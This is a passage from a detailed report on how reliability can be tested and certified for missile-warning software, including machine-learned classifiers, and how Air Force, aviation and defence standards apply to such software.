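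They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. Extra copies would not shorten testing for missile warning, because ten copies of a classifier that receive data from the same satellites will process the same events and give the same answers, providing no more evidence than one.

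Engineers have also tried to extrapolate from the faults they find and fix. A program fails less often as they repair it, so they fit a curve to its past failure rates to predict the next one. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over five repairs. By their curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the standard for flight controls, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

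Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing finds the most frequent faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose faults were being fixed. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the system's total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

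They also derived a simple formula for a program that has not failed at all. If an assessor has no other evidence, and the program has run without failure for a time *T*, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is:

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

A system that has run without failure for any length of time thus has an even chance of running as long again. According to DeLauer, the repaired 427M had worked for six months without a flaw by May 1981. On that evidence alone, it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting another six months and about a 5 per cent chance of lasting ten years. DeLauer had other evidence, including the new error checks, and the formula shows how much the case for the repairs had to rest on it.

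The limit this work places on what testing can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They reject the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that later writers have sometimes attributed to the work. A small protection program for a reactor may permit far stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

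### What earlier evidence can add

A trial can be shorter if the assessor already has good reason to trust the component. With Bayesian methods, the assessor expresses that trust as a prior, meaning how probable each possible failure rate seems before the trial, and then updates it with the test results. For very reliable systems, there are so few results that the prior largely determines the answer, so an unjustified prior can make a dangerous system look safe.

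Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this danger. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90 per cent confident that the target has been met". The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to software that may have no faults at all. Let *P* be the prior probability that it has none. If it does have faults, let *x* be the chance that it would nevertheless get through the test period. After a clean test, the chance that it will get through another period of equal length is:

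[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*²] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

The clean test almost rules out faults that would cause frequent failures, and faults that would hardly ever cause one matter little, so the worst case lies in between. If the prior probability that the system has no faults, *P*, is 0.5, the worst case occurs when a faulty system's chance of passing the test, *x*, is about 0.41. The chance of another clean period of the same length is then 83 per cent. For *P* = 0.9, the worst case is 97 per cent. An assessor with no prior evidence could claim only 50 per cent from the same test.

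This is a large gain, but it depends on justifying *P*. An organisation might cite its earlier products as evidence, but Strigini and Povyakalo note that nobody can be certain those were free of faults either. Even a perfect record would support only a moderate claim. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an organisation that has succeeded in ten out of ten projects has an 11/12, or 92 per cent, chance of succeeding in the next.

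The argument suits simple software better than learned software. An engineer might reasonably believe that NORAD's 1980 check on outgoing messages contains no faults, but could not believe the same of a classifier that sorts thousands of ambiguous tracks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers of self-driving cars should draw much of their prior confidence from simple safety devices around the learned software, such as one that stops the car. Missile warning has no manoeuvre as safe as stopping, but a separate check for corrupted messages or catalogued space debris could provide similar confidence about particular failures.

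When prior evidence is weak, caution makes the test longer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a program must handle to justify 99 per cent confidence that it will also handle the next 46. The first column of figures assumes a conventional prior in which all failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The second keeps only a few broad statements from that prior and takes the worst case:

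| Failures during the test | Demands needed, conventional prior | Demands needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,602 | About 39,000 to 47,000 |
| One | 9,229 | About 52,000 to 63,000 |

The conventional prior shortens the test about tenfold by adding details that no evidence supports, though it looks neutral. With some sets of beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure will be enough.

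The kind of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. An assessor might believe only that the classifier's total error rate is above zero. A good classifier could then be one that sometimes misses hazards but practically never raises a false alarm. A single false alarm would count so heavily against that possibility that the assessor's conservative confidence would fall to zero and stay there. An assessor told only that one failure had occurred would not see this problem and could regain confidence after enough successes.

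Less detailed records can therefore justify a stronger claim than the full facts would. To avoid both results, the assessor needs separate evidence on how rare each kind of error can realistically be. For missile warning, the log needs to count false warnings and missed launches separately, not just total errors.

### Missed attacks

The rule of three sets no limit on the rate of missed attacks, because the number of attacks tested, *n*, is zero. Testers have to use other launches instead, and those are also few. Northrop Grumman's classifier discarded no real launches in its trial, but if the trial included only about 80, the classifier could still be discarding almost 4 per cent of them. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take 3,000 launches without a miss, or 50 years at about five launches a month.

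If an attack involved 200 missiles and each had an independent 4 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the system would almost certainly detect at least 180 of them. But the misses might not be independent, because a new type of missile, or smoke and heat from the first explosions, could affect every track at once. Tests on single launches would not reveal this.

Missed launches are also harder to count than false alarms. The system records a false alarm, and within about half an hour everyone knows that no warhead has landed. It has no record of a test launch it missed, so testers would learn of the launch only from another source, such as a different sensor or an announcement by the country that fired the missile.

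### Simulations, test launches and recordings

Testers don't have to wait for events if they can create or replay them. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this helps when a system rarely receives inputs. A computer that needs a tenth of a second per case could process 77,000 recorded events in a little over two hours. This would replace the 30-year trial if the recordings tested the system as well as real events would.

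Simulation can produce almost any number of test cases. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has weakened the old objection that testing takes too long. But there is still doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the method for judging answers is reliable.

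Suppose that a fraction *g* of real events involve something the simulator leaves out, and that the component may fail on all of them. After *n* simulated events without a failure, its real failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* + *g*. If *g* is one in 10,000, even a billion simulated events cannot bring this bound below one in 10,000. At the 1980 rate of events, that bound would allow a false warning every four years. Simulated events cannot be used to estimate *g*, because none of them include what the simulator leaves out.

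Missile tests and space launches avoid this problem because the rockets are real. American sensors detected the four Soviet submarine missiles of March 1980, which was good evidence that they could detect that type of missile from those waters. Such launches usually involve one rocket or a few, often from familiar sites. Oko's engineers had probably practised on launches from California, where the background differs from that of the missile fields in Montana. Space rockets add cases, but their engines and flight paths differ from those of missiles. These launches can support a claim about detecting single rockets in peacetime, but they are much weaker evidence about detecting hundreds in a war.

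Replaying archived data is a fast way to test a classifier against real backgrounds and real sensor noise. It works better for missile warning than for cars. Salako and Muhammad explain that when a car's safety monitor applies the brakes, it changes what happens next, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. A warning classifier does not alter a missile's flight, so the recording remains valid whatever the classifier's output.

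However, the archive contains only what earlier equipment kept. American satellites of the Cold War discarded most of their data in orbit, so a replay cannot include any faint signals lost this way. If developers trained the component on the same recordings, good results may show only that it has learned those examples. The famous false warnings are useful test cases because everyone knows about them, but this also makes them poor statistical evidence, since developers will adjust the software until it passes.

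### Running silently beside the live system

In a silent trial, the component receives live data and its developers record its output, but no officer sees it. This exposes the component to current sensors and to conditions that nobody thought to simulate. Testers can score the records as they did in a large American trial of warning devices in road vehicles. According to Salako and Muhammad, the equipment in that trial recorded data ten times a second alongside video, and testers classified the results as valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts or correct silences.

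A silent trial runs in real time, so the 30-year figure applies in full. A year without a false high-level warning would show only that the rate is probably below three a year. The rate in 1979 and 1980 was about 2.7 a year, so one such year could not rule out that the new component was as bad as the system that produced those alarms.

Retraining makes this worse, because it can change the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, where a repair can add a new fault and only a long run without failures gives confidence that it has not. If developers retrain a classifier every year, no version will have more than a year's record. Zhao and colleagues have a method for applying some evidence from an old version to a new one, but it requires justified beliefs about how the two failure rates are related.

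Silent running is better at finding problems than at proving their absence. A component that raised 20 false high-level warnings in its first year would clearly be unfit, and testers would know within months. Silent running may also support a gradual introduction. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which an operator begins with limited use, where a failure would do little harm, and expands it as safe experience accumulates. A warning centre could first let a classifier sort routine tracks for later review, well before its output could contribute to an emergency conference.

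### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a component has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that no tester would have tried.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose that it takes a brightness *x* between 0 and 2 and computes a score:

score = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

An engineer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds the limits of each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the score, which is their difference, lies between −1 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the claim. An exact method splits the range at *x* = 1, where the second part switches on. Below that point the score equals *x*, which is at most 1. Above it the score is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is always 1. The two cases together prove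 the claim for the whole range.

Each unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 units could create about a million billion. A practical verifier uses quickly computed bounds to settle many cases at once and considers them separately only where it must. Verification gets harder as the network grows and as the proof must cover a wider range of inputs.

A typical claim about a classifier is that no change smaller than a certain size to a recorded launch will alter the label "missile". Proving this would be valuable against deliberate deception. For the invented classifier with 36 features described earlier, a proof would give the true limit that random tests failed to reveal. But the proof covers only small changes to that one recording, so it doesn't apply to a missile whose plume looks different.

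Engineers could also try to prove some broader claims, for example that a classifier never labels an object a missile if it is moving below a certain speed. But they cannot formally state the property they most want, that the classifier labels every missile correctly, because there is no complete mathematical description of how missiles look to a sensor.

Proofs also apply only to a model of the system and its surroundings, and that model may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a more basic problem than mistakes in the proofs, which better tools can reduce. Oko's engineers could have proved that their software rejected all reflections up to a certain brightness, but the proof would not have applied on 26 September 1983 if sunlight reflected from high clouds was brighter than that. A proof about the 427M's message software would not have covered a chip that altered the messages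 afterwards. In both cases, the software could have met its specification while the system still gave a false warning.

Formal results can still strengthen the prior in a conservative Bayesian calculation, and Zhao and colleagues list them among the evidence an assessor might use for learned software. How much they should count is unclear. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Proofs do have a practical advantage for software that changes often, because engineers can rerun the verifier after each retraining, whereas a 30-year trial would have to start over.

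## What current certification standards demand

Certifiers cannot run a 30-year trial before approving software, so they rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built and checked it. The public rules closest to missile warning are the US Air Force's criteria for nuclear weapon software and civil aviation's standard for software on aircraft. Both depend on a reviewer being able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which is not possible with a trained neural network. Aviation regulators are working on other ways to check these networks, so far mainly for software whose failure would have limited consequences.

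### The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapon software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020) binds every organisation that designs, changes, evaluates or operates Air Force nuclear weapon systems. The Air Force last amended the manual in August 2022, and its publications site still carried that version in July 2026. A replacement may follow. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, more than 80 specialists met for three days in 2025 to rewrite the manual, and the Air Force expected to publish the new text later that year.

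The manual covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to authorise or monitor its use, or to make it safe. It does not list missile warning, because its rules centre on the "critical signal", a message or action that readies a weapon for use or makes it safe. An authorised person normally starts such a signal with a deliberate act, and the rules protect the path from that person to the weapon. A missile warning comes earlier and influences whether the person acts at all. One clause could extend some testing to a warning system, but only if engineers connected that system directly to software the manual covers.

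Some of the rules would still have helped NORAD. The Air Force manual requires critical signals to use bit patterns so different that two wrong bits cannot turn one valid pattern into another. NORAD's line-check messages of June 1980 had no such protection. If line checks and warnings had carried labels that followed this rule, one wrong bit could not have turned one label into the other. The manual also calls for independent review of test software that stands in for part of a weapon. A similar rule at NORAD would have brought outside reviewers to the test equipment behind the November 1979 alarm, though they might not have found the leak.

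Other rules would be harder to apply to warning systems, which have no equivalent of a weapon's safe state. When weapon software detects a serious fault that it cannot correct, it must stop sending critical signals and return to a known safe state. The manual generally treats a weapon's failure to respond to a launch order as a reliability problem, not a safety problem.

### Independent cross-check analysis

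The Air Force Safety Center decides how closely others must check each piece of software. It has three main options:

| Type of check | Who carries it out | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety regression testing | The developer, or a body the programme office chooses | An update elsewhere has not disturbed the critical signals |
| Nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation | An independent organisation | The software meets its nuclear safety requirements |
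| Nuclear safety cross-check analysis | An independent organisation with extra security | The software also does nothing else that could endanger safety, including through sabotage |

Cross-check analysis applies to software that can create, alter or validate a critical signal. The reviewers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer, and cannot belong to the same company. They write their own requirements and tests to look for sabotage and unintended actions, and they withhold the tests from the developer so that it cannot tailor the software to pass them. A reviewer who leaves cannot join the developer's team on the same programme for three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer. At the end, the reviewers should rebuild the software from source code and compare the result bit by bit with the delivered version.

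These rules remove several of the shared causes of error that weaken a second opinion. They leave at least one, because they call for both teams to use the same tools to turn source code into a working program, even though each team acquires its own copy. A fault in those tools could affect both versions, and the bit-by-bit comparison would still show a match. Tests on production hardware might reveal the fault.

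The Pentagon enforces the requirement for independent checking. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) examined three types of aircraft that carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb and found that the Air Force had complied with the design certification requirements, which include independent verification and validation. The work is expensive. ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance* reports a $99.1 million contract for cross-check analysis and related evaluations of the Minuteman III, the US land-based missile.

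One provision is especially relevant to sensor fusion. If a weapon navigates with two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and an inertial system (which tracks position by measuring the weapon's own movements), those sources may not need independent evaluations. But the software that combines them would "most likely" need a full cross-check analysis, because its output helps confirm that the weapon is in the right place. By the same reasoning, software that merged infrared and radar data into one missile warning would need closer scrutiny than the software for either sensor.

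### A learned component under the Air Force's rules

The manual does not mention AI or machine learning, but it defines software broadly enough to include parameters and data files that affect how a weapon operates. That definition would cover a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The developer must trace safety requirements down to the smallest unit of the software, typically a single function. Reviewers should also be able to read and audit all source code, including code that another program generated. The developer of a neural network could formally meet these rules by treating the whole network as one function, tracing it to the requirement "identify missiles" and supplying a few pages of readable code that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. Reviewers would understand the arithmetic but not why the network had labelled a particular cloud a missile.

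The manual also forbids software that can modify its own instructions. Read literally, this rule would not stop a network from learning in service, because learning changes the network's weights and not its instructions. But the Air Force may field only certified configurations, and this would probably rule out such learning, because a network whose weights changed after certification would no longer match the version reviewers approved. A network with fixed weights would break neither rule.

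Retraining would be possible but slow. After a change to software that needs cross-check analysis, the independent team must also examine every component that exchanges data with it. Moving the software to a different processor can require a new analysis even if the code is unchanged. The Air Force does not allow continuous delivery (frequent, automated updates) for its most critical software. DIU's request for a threat-warning system, by contrast, favours bidders who can automate retraining.

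A programme office can apply for a deviation from any requirement, so none of this amounts to an absolute ban. Some of the rules are only recommendations. The manual uses "shall" for traceability and the ban on self-modifying code, but "should" for readable source code.

### What is public about certifying warning systems

Warning data from the infrared satellites have their own certifier, an office of US Strategic Command. It decides whether the data are fit for a particular use, and its approval does not by itself show how closely anyone has examined the software.

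Some of the rules for nuclear command are classified. The Air Force manual's references include a 2019 Pentagon instruction on minimum standards for securing nuclear command and control communications. The instruction's title is public, but its number begins with S, the Pentagon's prefix for secret instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public manual whether warning software receives an independent cross-check.

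### How aviation certifies ordinary software

Civil aviation's main software standard is public in much more detail. Committees in the United States and Europe published it in 2011 as DO-178C and ED-12C. Regulators in both places accept it as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules, though it is not a law.

The work begins with a safety assessment, which asks what would happen if the software failed. The answer sets the assurance level, and higher levels demand more evidence:

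| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Engineers then write requirements for the software and break them down until a programmer can turn each one into code. Reviewers check that every requirement leads to code and that all code serves a requirement. Testers base their tests on the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests have run, a measurement called structural coverage. If the tests leave some code unrun, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

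The levels matter even for a simple rule. Suppose a program should raise an alert only if an infrared sensor *and* a radar detect a missile, but the programmer has typed "or" by mistake. A test in which both sensors detect something runs every statement, which is enough for Level C, and the program gives the right answer. Level B also requires a test that should produce no alert. Testers could choose one in which neither sensor detects anything, and the program would pass again. Level A requires tests showing that a change in either sensor's result alone changes the outcome. One of these tests has an infrared detection but no radar detection, and the program would raise a false alert.

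DO-178C relies on indirect evidence that software is dependable. If engineers have written down everything the software should do and checked that the code does that and nothing else, few serious faults should remain. The standard does not require developers to measure a failure rate, which testing could not establish at the highest levels. The 427M's deferred requirements show the weakness of this approach, since tracing every requirement to code does not protect against a missing requirement.

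### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how machine learning disrupts this process. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want to sell such systems, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. For a missile classifier, the chain would break as follows:

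1. **Requirements.** An engineer can write "the software shall identify missiles", but the training examples have to supply the detail.
2. **Traceability.** Training may produce millions of weights. No single weight implements a particular requirement, so a reviewer cannot ask why it has the value it does.
3. **Code review.** The program that runs the network is short and may be free of errors. The behaviour that needs review is in the weights.
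4. **Coverage.** A typical network performs the same calculations on every input, so a single test can run all the code.
5. **Installation.** Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for smaller ones. Differences in software or rounding can change its answers.

The tiny network from the discussion of mathematical proof illustrates the coverage problem. It computes max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1). Suppose training had given the second term half its proper weight. A single test at *x* = 0.5 would run every line of code, achieving full coverage, but it would miss the fault because the correct and faulty networks both give 0.5. At *x* = 2, the correct network gives 1 and the faulty one gives 1.5.

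Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained network with fixed weights responds consistently to similar inputs, so testers can repeat a test and expect the same result. They can also verify the code around the network in the usual way. But they can no longer argue that they have checked everything the software can do.

### Aviation's new rules for machine learning

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes the gaps the committee identified in existing standards. The committee then began drafting a new standard, to be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

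*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) presents the committee's seventh draft to US regulators. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, after a second ballot in March. The draft applies only up to Level C, and only to models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. It excludes human factors and information security, on which EUROCAE has planned separate reports for the end of 2026. For missile warning, the excluded subjects would include automation bias and some forms of deliberate deception.

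The draft adds a stage between the system requirements and the ordinary software standards. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, then collect and check its data. They train a model and test it on separate data, then install it on the real hardware and confirm that it behaves as it did in testing. DO-178C still governs the surrounding code.

This creates a different kind of traceability, in which an investigator could follow a wrong answer back to a particular version of the model, its training run and its data. That would help if someone had mislabelled a group of images. But the investigator could not tell from the record which images had caused the error, or whether another unusual input would produce a similar one.

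The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its own guidance alongside the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA asks developers for evidence that their data suit the intended conditions and that the model tolerates small disturbances. Developers must also calculate a limit on how much worse the model might perform on new data than on the data they used to develop it. Such limits usually depend on the new data coming from the same source, so they would not hold after a distribution shift.

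At first, EASA will not accept learned components at assurance Levels A or B, and a component's level is not lowered for being a small part of a larger system. These levels are separate from EASA's numbered "AI levels", which describe how much a system does without a person. An AI system that only advises a pilot could still need a high assurance level if bad advice could cause a crash.

Most of the European framework was still at the proposal stage in September 2026, when EASA (2026) summarised it for Asian and Pacific regulators. Its technical scope is growing faster than the set of binding rules. The detailed specifications that the agency proposed on 10 November 2025 cover learning from labelled and unlabelled data but leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey,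 2025) reported that a further proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and on operations with no person present.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. In the first case it agreed, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, a Level D function. Collins described the network, its data, its training and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. The network replaced an algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers could in principle compare the two on any number of inputs. They could not test a missile warning network this way, because no existing algorithm already gives the right answers.

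The FAA also plans to begin with models that do not change in service. It has criticised the draft standard for concentrating on how developers build a model and giving too little attention to the finished product. It expects developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and its behaviour outside the intended conditions, and to show that the installed system meets them. Both kinds of evidence would be useful for missile warning. A careful development process could reveal that the data contained no examples of autumn sunlight, and tests of the finished model could expose an error the process missed.

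### Where a missile classifier would fall

Aviation's rules do not cover missile warning, but applying them to a missile-warning classifier would mean deciding what assurance level it needs. Its developers would have a weak case for a low level if they argued that it only advises an officer, as the Collins network advises a pilot. A pilot can ignore a suggested altitude and continue safely, but an officer who ignores a missile warning may be ignoring an attack.

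The level should also depend on whether people check the output. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work, EASA may not require formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the results, but it does if people rely on results they have not checked. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A classifier that labels tracks and leaves all of them on the screen could qualify for lighter treatment if officers have the time and data to check its labels. A classifier that hides tracks could not, because nobody would see what it had removed.

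### Defence rules on AI

Defence ministries also have rules written specifically for AI and autonomy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires developers to verify and validate the hardware and software and to test the weapon under realistic conditions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive governs weapons, so it does not apply to software that only reports a missile.

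The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout British defence, and its directive part is mandatory for defence staff. It mainly assigns responsibility and requires teams to assess and manage risks. It has no equivalent of DO-178C's coverage tests.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are more general still. They require AI to be "traceable", meaning that staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design. In aviation, the word has a stricter meaning, that each requirement can be connected to a piece of code, so a learned component could satisfy the Pentagon's principle and still fail the aviation standard.

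Recent US legislation adds little on testing warning software. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025 bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This restricts suppliers but does not establish whether a permitted product works. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises a Senate bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A classifier that reports missiles to an officer falls outside both that prohibition and that definition.

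The table compares the rules that contain specific requirements for testing or evidence:

| Rules | Scope and force | Main evidence | Learned components | Independent reviewer | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force manual | Nuclear weapon software; binding, but deviations are possible | Traceable requirements, code analysis, tests | No specific rules | A separate organisation for critical software | Changes to critical software, its tools or its processor |
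| DO-178C | Aircraft software; an accepted route to approval | Traceable requirements, reviews, tests, coverage | No specific rules | The regulator; at higher levels, developers also need a second person for some checks | Changes to the software, its tools or its hardware |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 and EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation, initially up to Level C; drafts and proposals | Data quality, performance on new data, robustness, correct installation | Initially, fixed models that learned from labelled data | The regulator | Changes to the hardware or development tools, depending on their impact |
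| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; binding | Verification, validation, realistic tests | Allowed | Senior officials, for some autonomous weapons | Changes to the weapon, including those from machine learning |

The Air Force manual's triggers are changes that engineers make to a system, but distribution shift can make a learned component less reliable without any such change. EASA suggests that regulators ask developers, in early discussions, how they will detect this after a system enters service, but this is not a rule for withdrawing a certificate.

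## Which standards the incidents support, and whether AI can meet them

Existing certification rules were not written for missile-warning software, and regulators are still working out how to treat trained networks. Past false warnings are another starting point. For each one, a certifier can ask which requirement would have prevented or exposed it, how a developer could show that a new system meets that requirement, and what this would cost.

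### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Incident behind it | Evidence a certifier could ask for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep test and live systems apart, and mark all synthetic data | Leaks of November 1979 and March 1980 | A map of every connection, and failed attempts to get test data onto a live display | Duplicate equipment |
| Check messages all the way from sensor to screen | Altered messages of May and June 1980 | Deliberate faults at each stage, with every altered message rejected | More data to send, and delay when a real warning arrives damaged |
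| Give officers sensor data that bypasses the learned component | November 1979 and June 1980, when such data exposed the error | Exercises with the component switched off or producing false output | Separate software and displays |
| Declare the operating conditions, and abstain outside them | Soviet alarm of 1983 | Test results for each condition, and tests that abstention works | More work for officers, perhaps during an attack |
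| Fix each model version, and retest after any change | Failure of the "software trap" on 6 June 1980 | A digital fingerprint of the approved model, and a review of every answer that changed | Slower response to new missiles |
| Record every false output, however brief | Six-second display of 28 May 1980 | Planted errors, with a count of how many staff recorded | Staff time, and officers' fear of blame |
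| Use a reviewer independent of the developer | NORAD's assurances after November 1979 | Separate management and funding, and tests the developer has not seen | Fees, and a shortage of specialists with security clearance |

The first requirement depends on what the system does when the mark separating test data from real data fails. In March 1980 the system treated data as real unless something identified them as a test, so one wrong switch setting produced a false warning. Engineers could reverse this default by having each live sensor sign its messages with a secret digital key and having live displays accept only signed messages. If signing failed, the live displays would reject a real warning, so officers would need a separate screen for unsigned data. Staff would also have to remove the key from a live station before testing it, or the station would sign the simulated data. Without the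 key, the station could not send normal warnings during the test.

A separate test facility is affordable. The one NORAD built after the alarms cost $16 million, while GAO put the cost overrun on NORAD's 427M computer system at $80 million to $100 million. But such a facility cannot replace tests of the live links. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, now head of US Strategic Command, promised "comprehensive end-to-end testing" of the warning system in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). Test data will therefore keep travelling over the same lines as real warnings.

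Checking messages from sensor to screen is harder when a classifier sits in between, because the classifier turns measurements into an assessment. A system could solve this by sending the signed sensor messages along with the assessment. If the assessment listed 200 missiles and the sensor messages contained none, ordinary software at the receiving end could flag the mismatch. This check would probably have exposed both the simulated attack of November 1979 and the altered counts of June 1980.

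Declared operating conditions are the hardest requirement for a learned component to meet, because it may assign high confidence to a signal unlike anything in its training data. Ordinary software can partly check these conditions by calculating the satellite's position and the angle of the sun, then looking up in a table how many test cases covered that combination. If there were none, it would switch off the classifier's output. This would guard against an untested alignment even if engineers did not know it was dangerous. The method would still miss any condition left out of the table, such as an unusual type of cloud.

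The incidents provide only weak support for keeping model versions fixed. NORAD installed its software trap within three days of the first June alarm, and the trap failed to stop the second. That is a reason to test changes before relying on them, but the rest of the case for fixed versions comes from how retraining works. Slow retesting would also delay improvements. NORAD calculated that a typical competitive computer upgrade took 64 months. If approving a retrained model took even a fifth as long, the version in service would always be at least a year behind.

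Most of the seven requirements apply to the equipment and organisations around the AI model, and ordinary engineering and management can meet them. The model can also meet the requirement for fixed versions if its operators accept the delay. It can only partly meet the remaining requirement, abstention.

### A safety case for an infrared filter

A safety case applies such requirements to one particular use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is a paper by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. To make the argument in a safety case stricter, it recommends that each step be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true.

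Consider a classifier that examines infrared tracks and labels some of them "probably false". Suppose that it performs like Northrop Grumman's software in its trial and correctly labels 80 per cent of false tracks. It handles the Space Force's 6,500 events a month, of which about five are real launches. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, suggests a form for the main claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. For this classifier, the claim could be:

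*When it labels tracks from the present satellites in peacetime, the classifier helps officers sort them without making a missed launch or a false warning unacceptably likely.*

Four claims would support it:

1. **The classifier seldom labels a real launch as false.** Testers replay recorded launches that the developers did not use in training. Ten years of recordings would contain about 600 launches. If the classifier mislabelled none of them, its error rate would probably be below 0.5 per cent.
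2. **Officers still examine the tracks it labels as false.** Exercises include real launches with wrong labels, and logs show which tracks officers open in daily work.
3. **The labels disappear outside the declared conditions.** Ordinary software checks the satellite, the sun's angle, the model version and the number of simultaneous tracks. Engineers can test this software thoroughly because it is simple.
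4. **The rest of the system works without the classifier.** Engineers disconnect it and confirm that every track, alarm and sensor display remains.

These claims do not yet prove the conclusion, because a faint launch may be hard for both the classifier and the officer. Suppose the classifier mislabels 0.5 per cent of launches and officers accept 8.3 per cent of wrong labels, the rate at which the West Point cadets accepted wrong advice in a much easier task. If the two kinds of error were independent, the system would miss about one launch in 2,400. In the worst case, officers would accept every wrong label, and the system would miss one in 200.

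A fifth claim is therefore needed about how well officers do on launches that the classifier gets wrong. Evidence would be scarce, because a classifier that passed the replay test would have made no such errors. Testers could instead use faint launches that the classifier only just labelled correctly, or simulate fainter ones.

The fourth claim is valuable because it gives the classifier a safe way to fail. A warning system as a whole has no safe state, but if the labels disappear, officers still have the tracks they would have had without the classifier. In a mass attack, the number of simultaneous tracks would exceed the declared limit and all labels would disappear. The safety case therefore depends on the warning centre keeping enough staff to manage without the classifier, and it would fail if managers cut staff because the labels save time.

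### Annotating, suppressing or raising an alarm

The same classifier would need different evidence if it had more power than this. The table uses the 0.5 per cent limit from the replay test for the first two options and assumes about 60 real launches a year. For the third, it assumes a false alarm for one in 10,000 harmless events.

| Power | Main error it risks | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
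| Annotate: label a track but leave it on screen | An officer dismisses a real launch because of its label | One launch lost every 18 to 40 years, if the errors are independent |
| Suppress: remove a track from the screen | A missed launch that no officer can notice | One launch lost about every three years |
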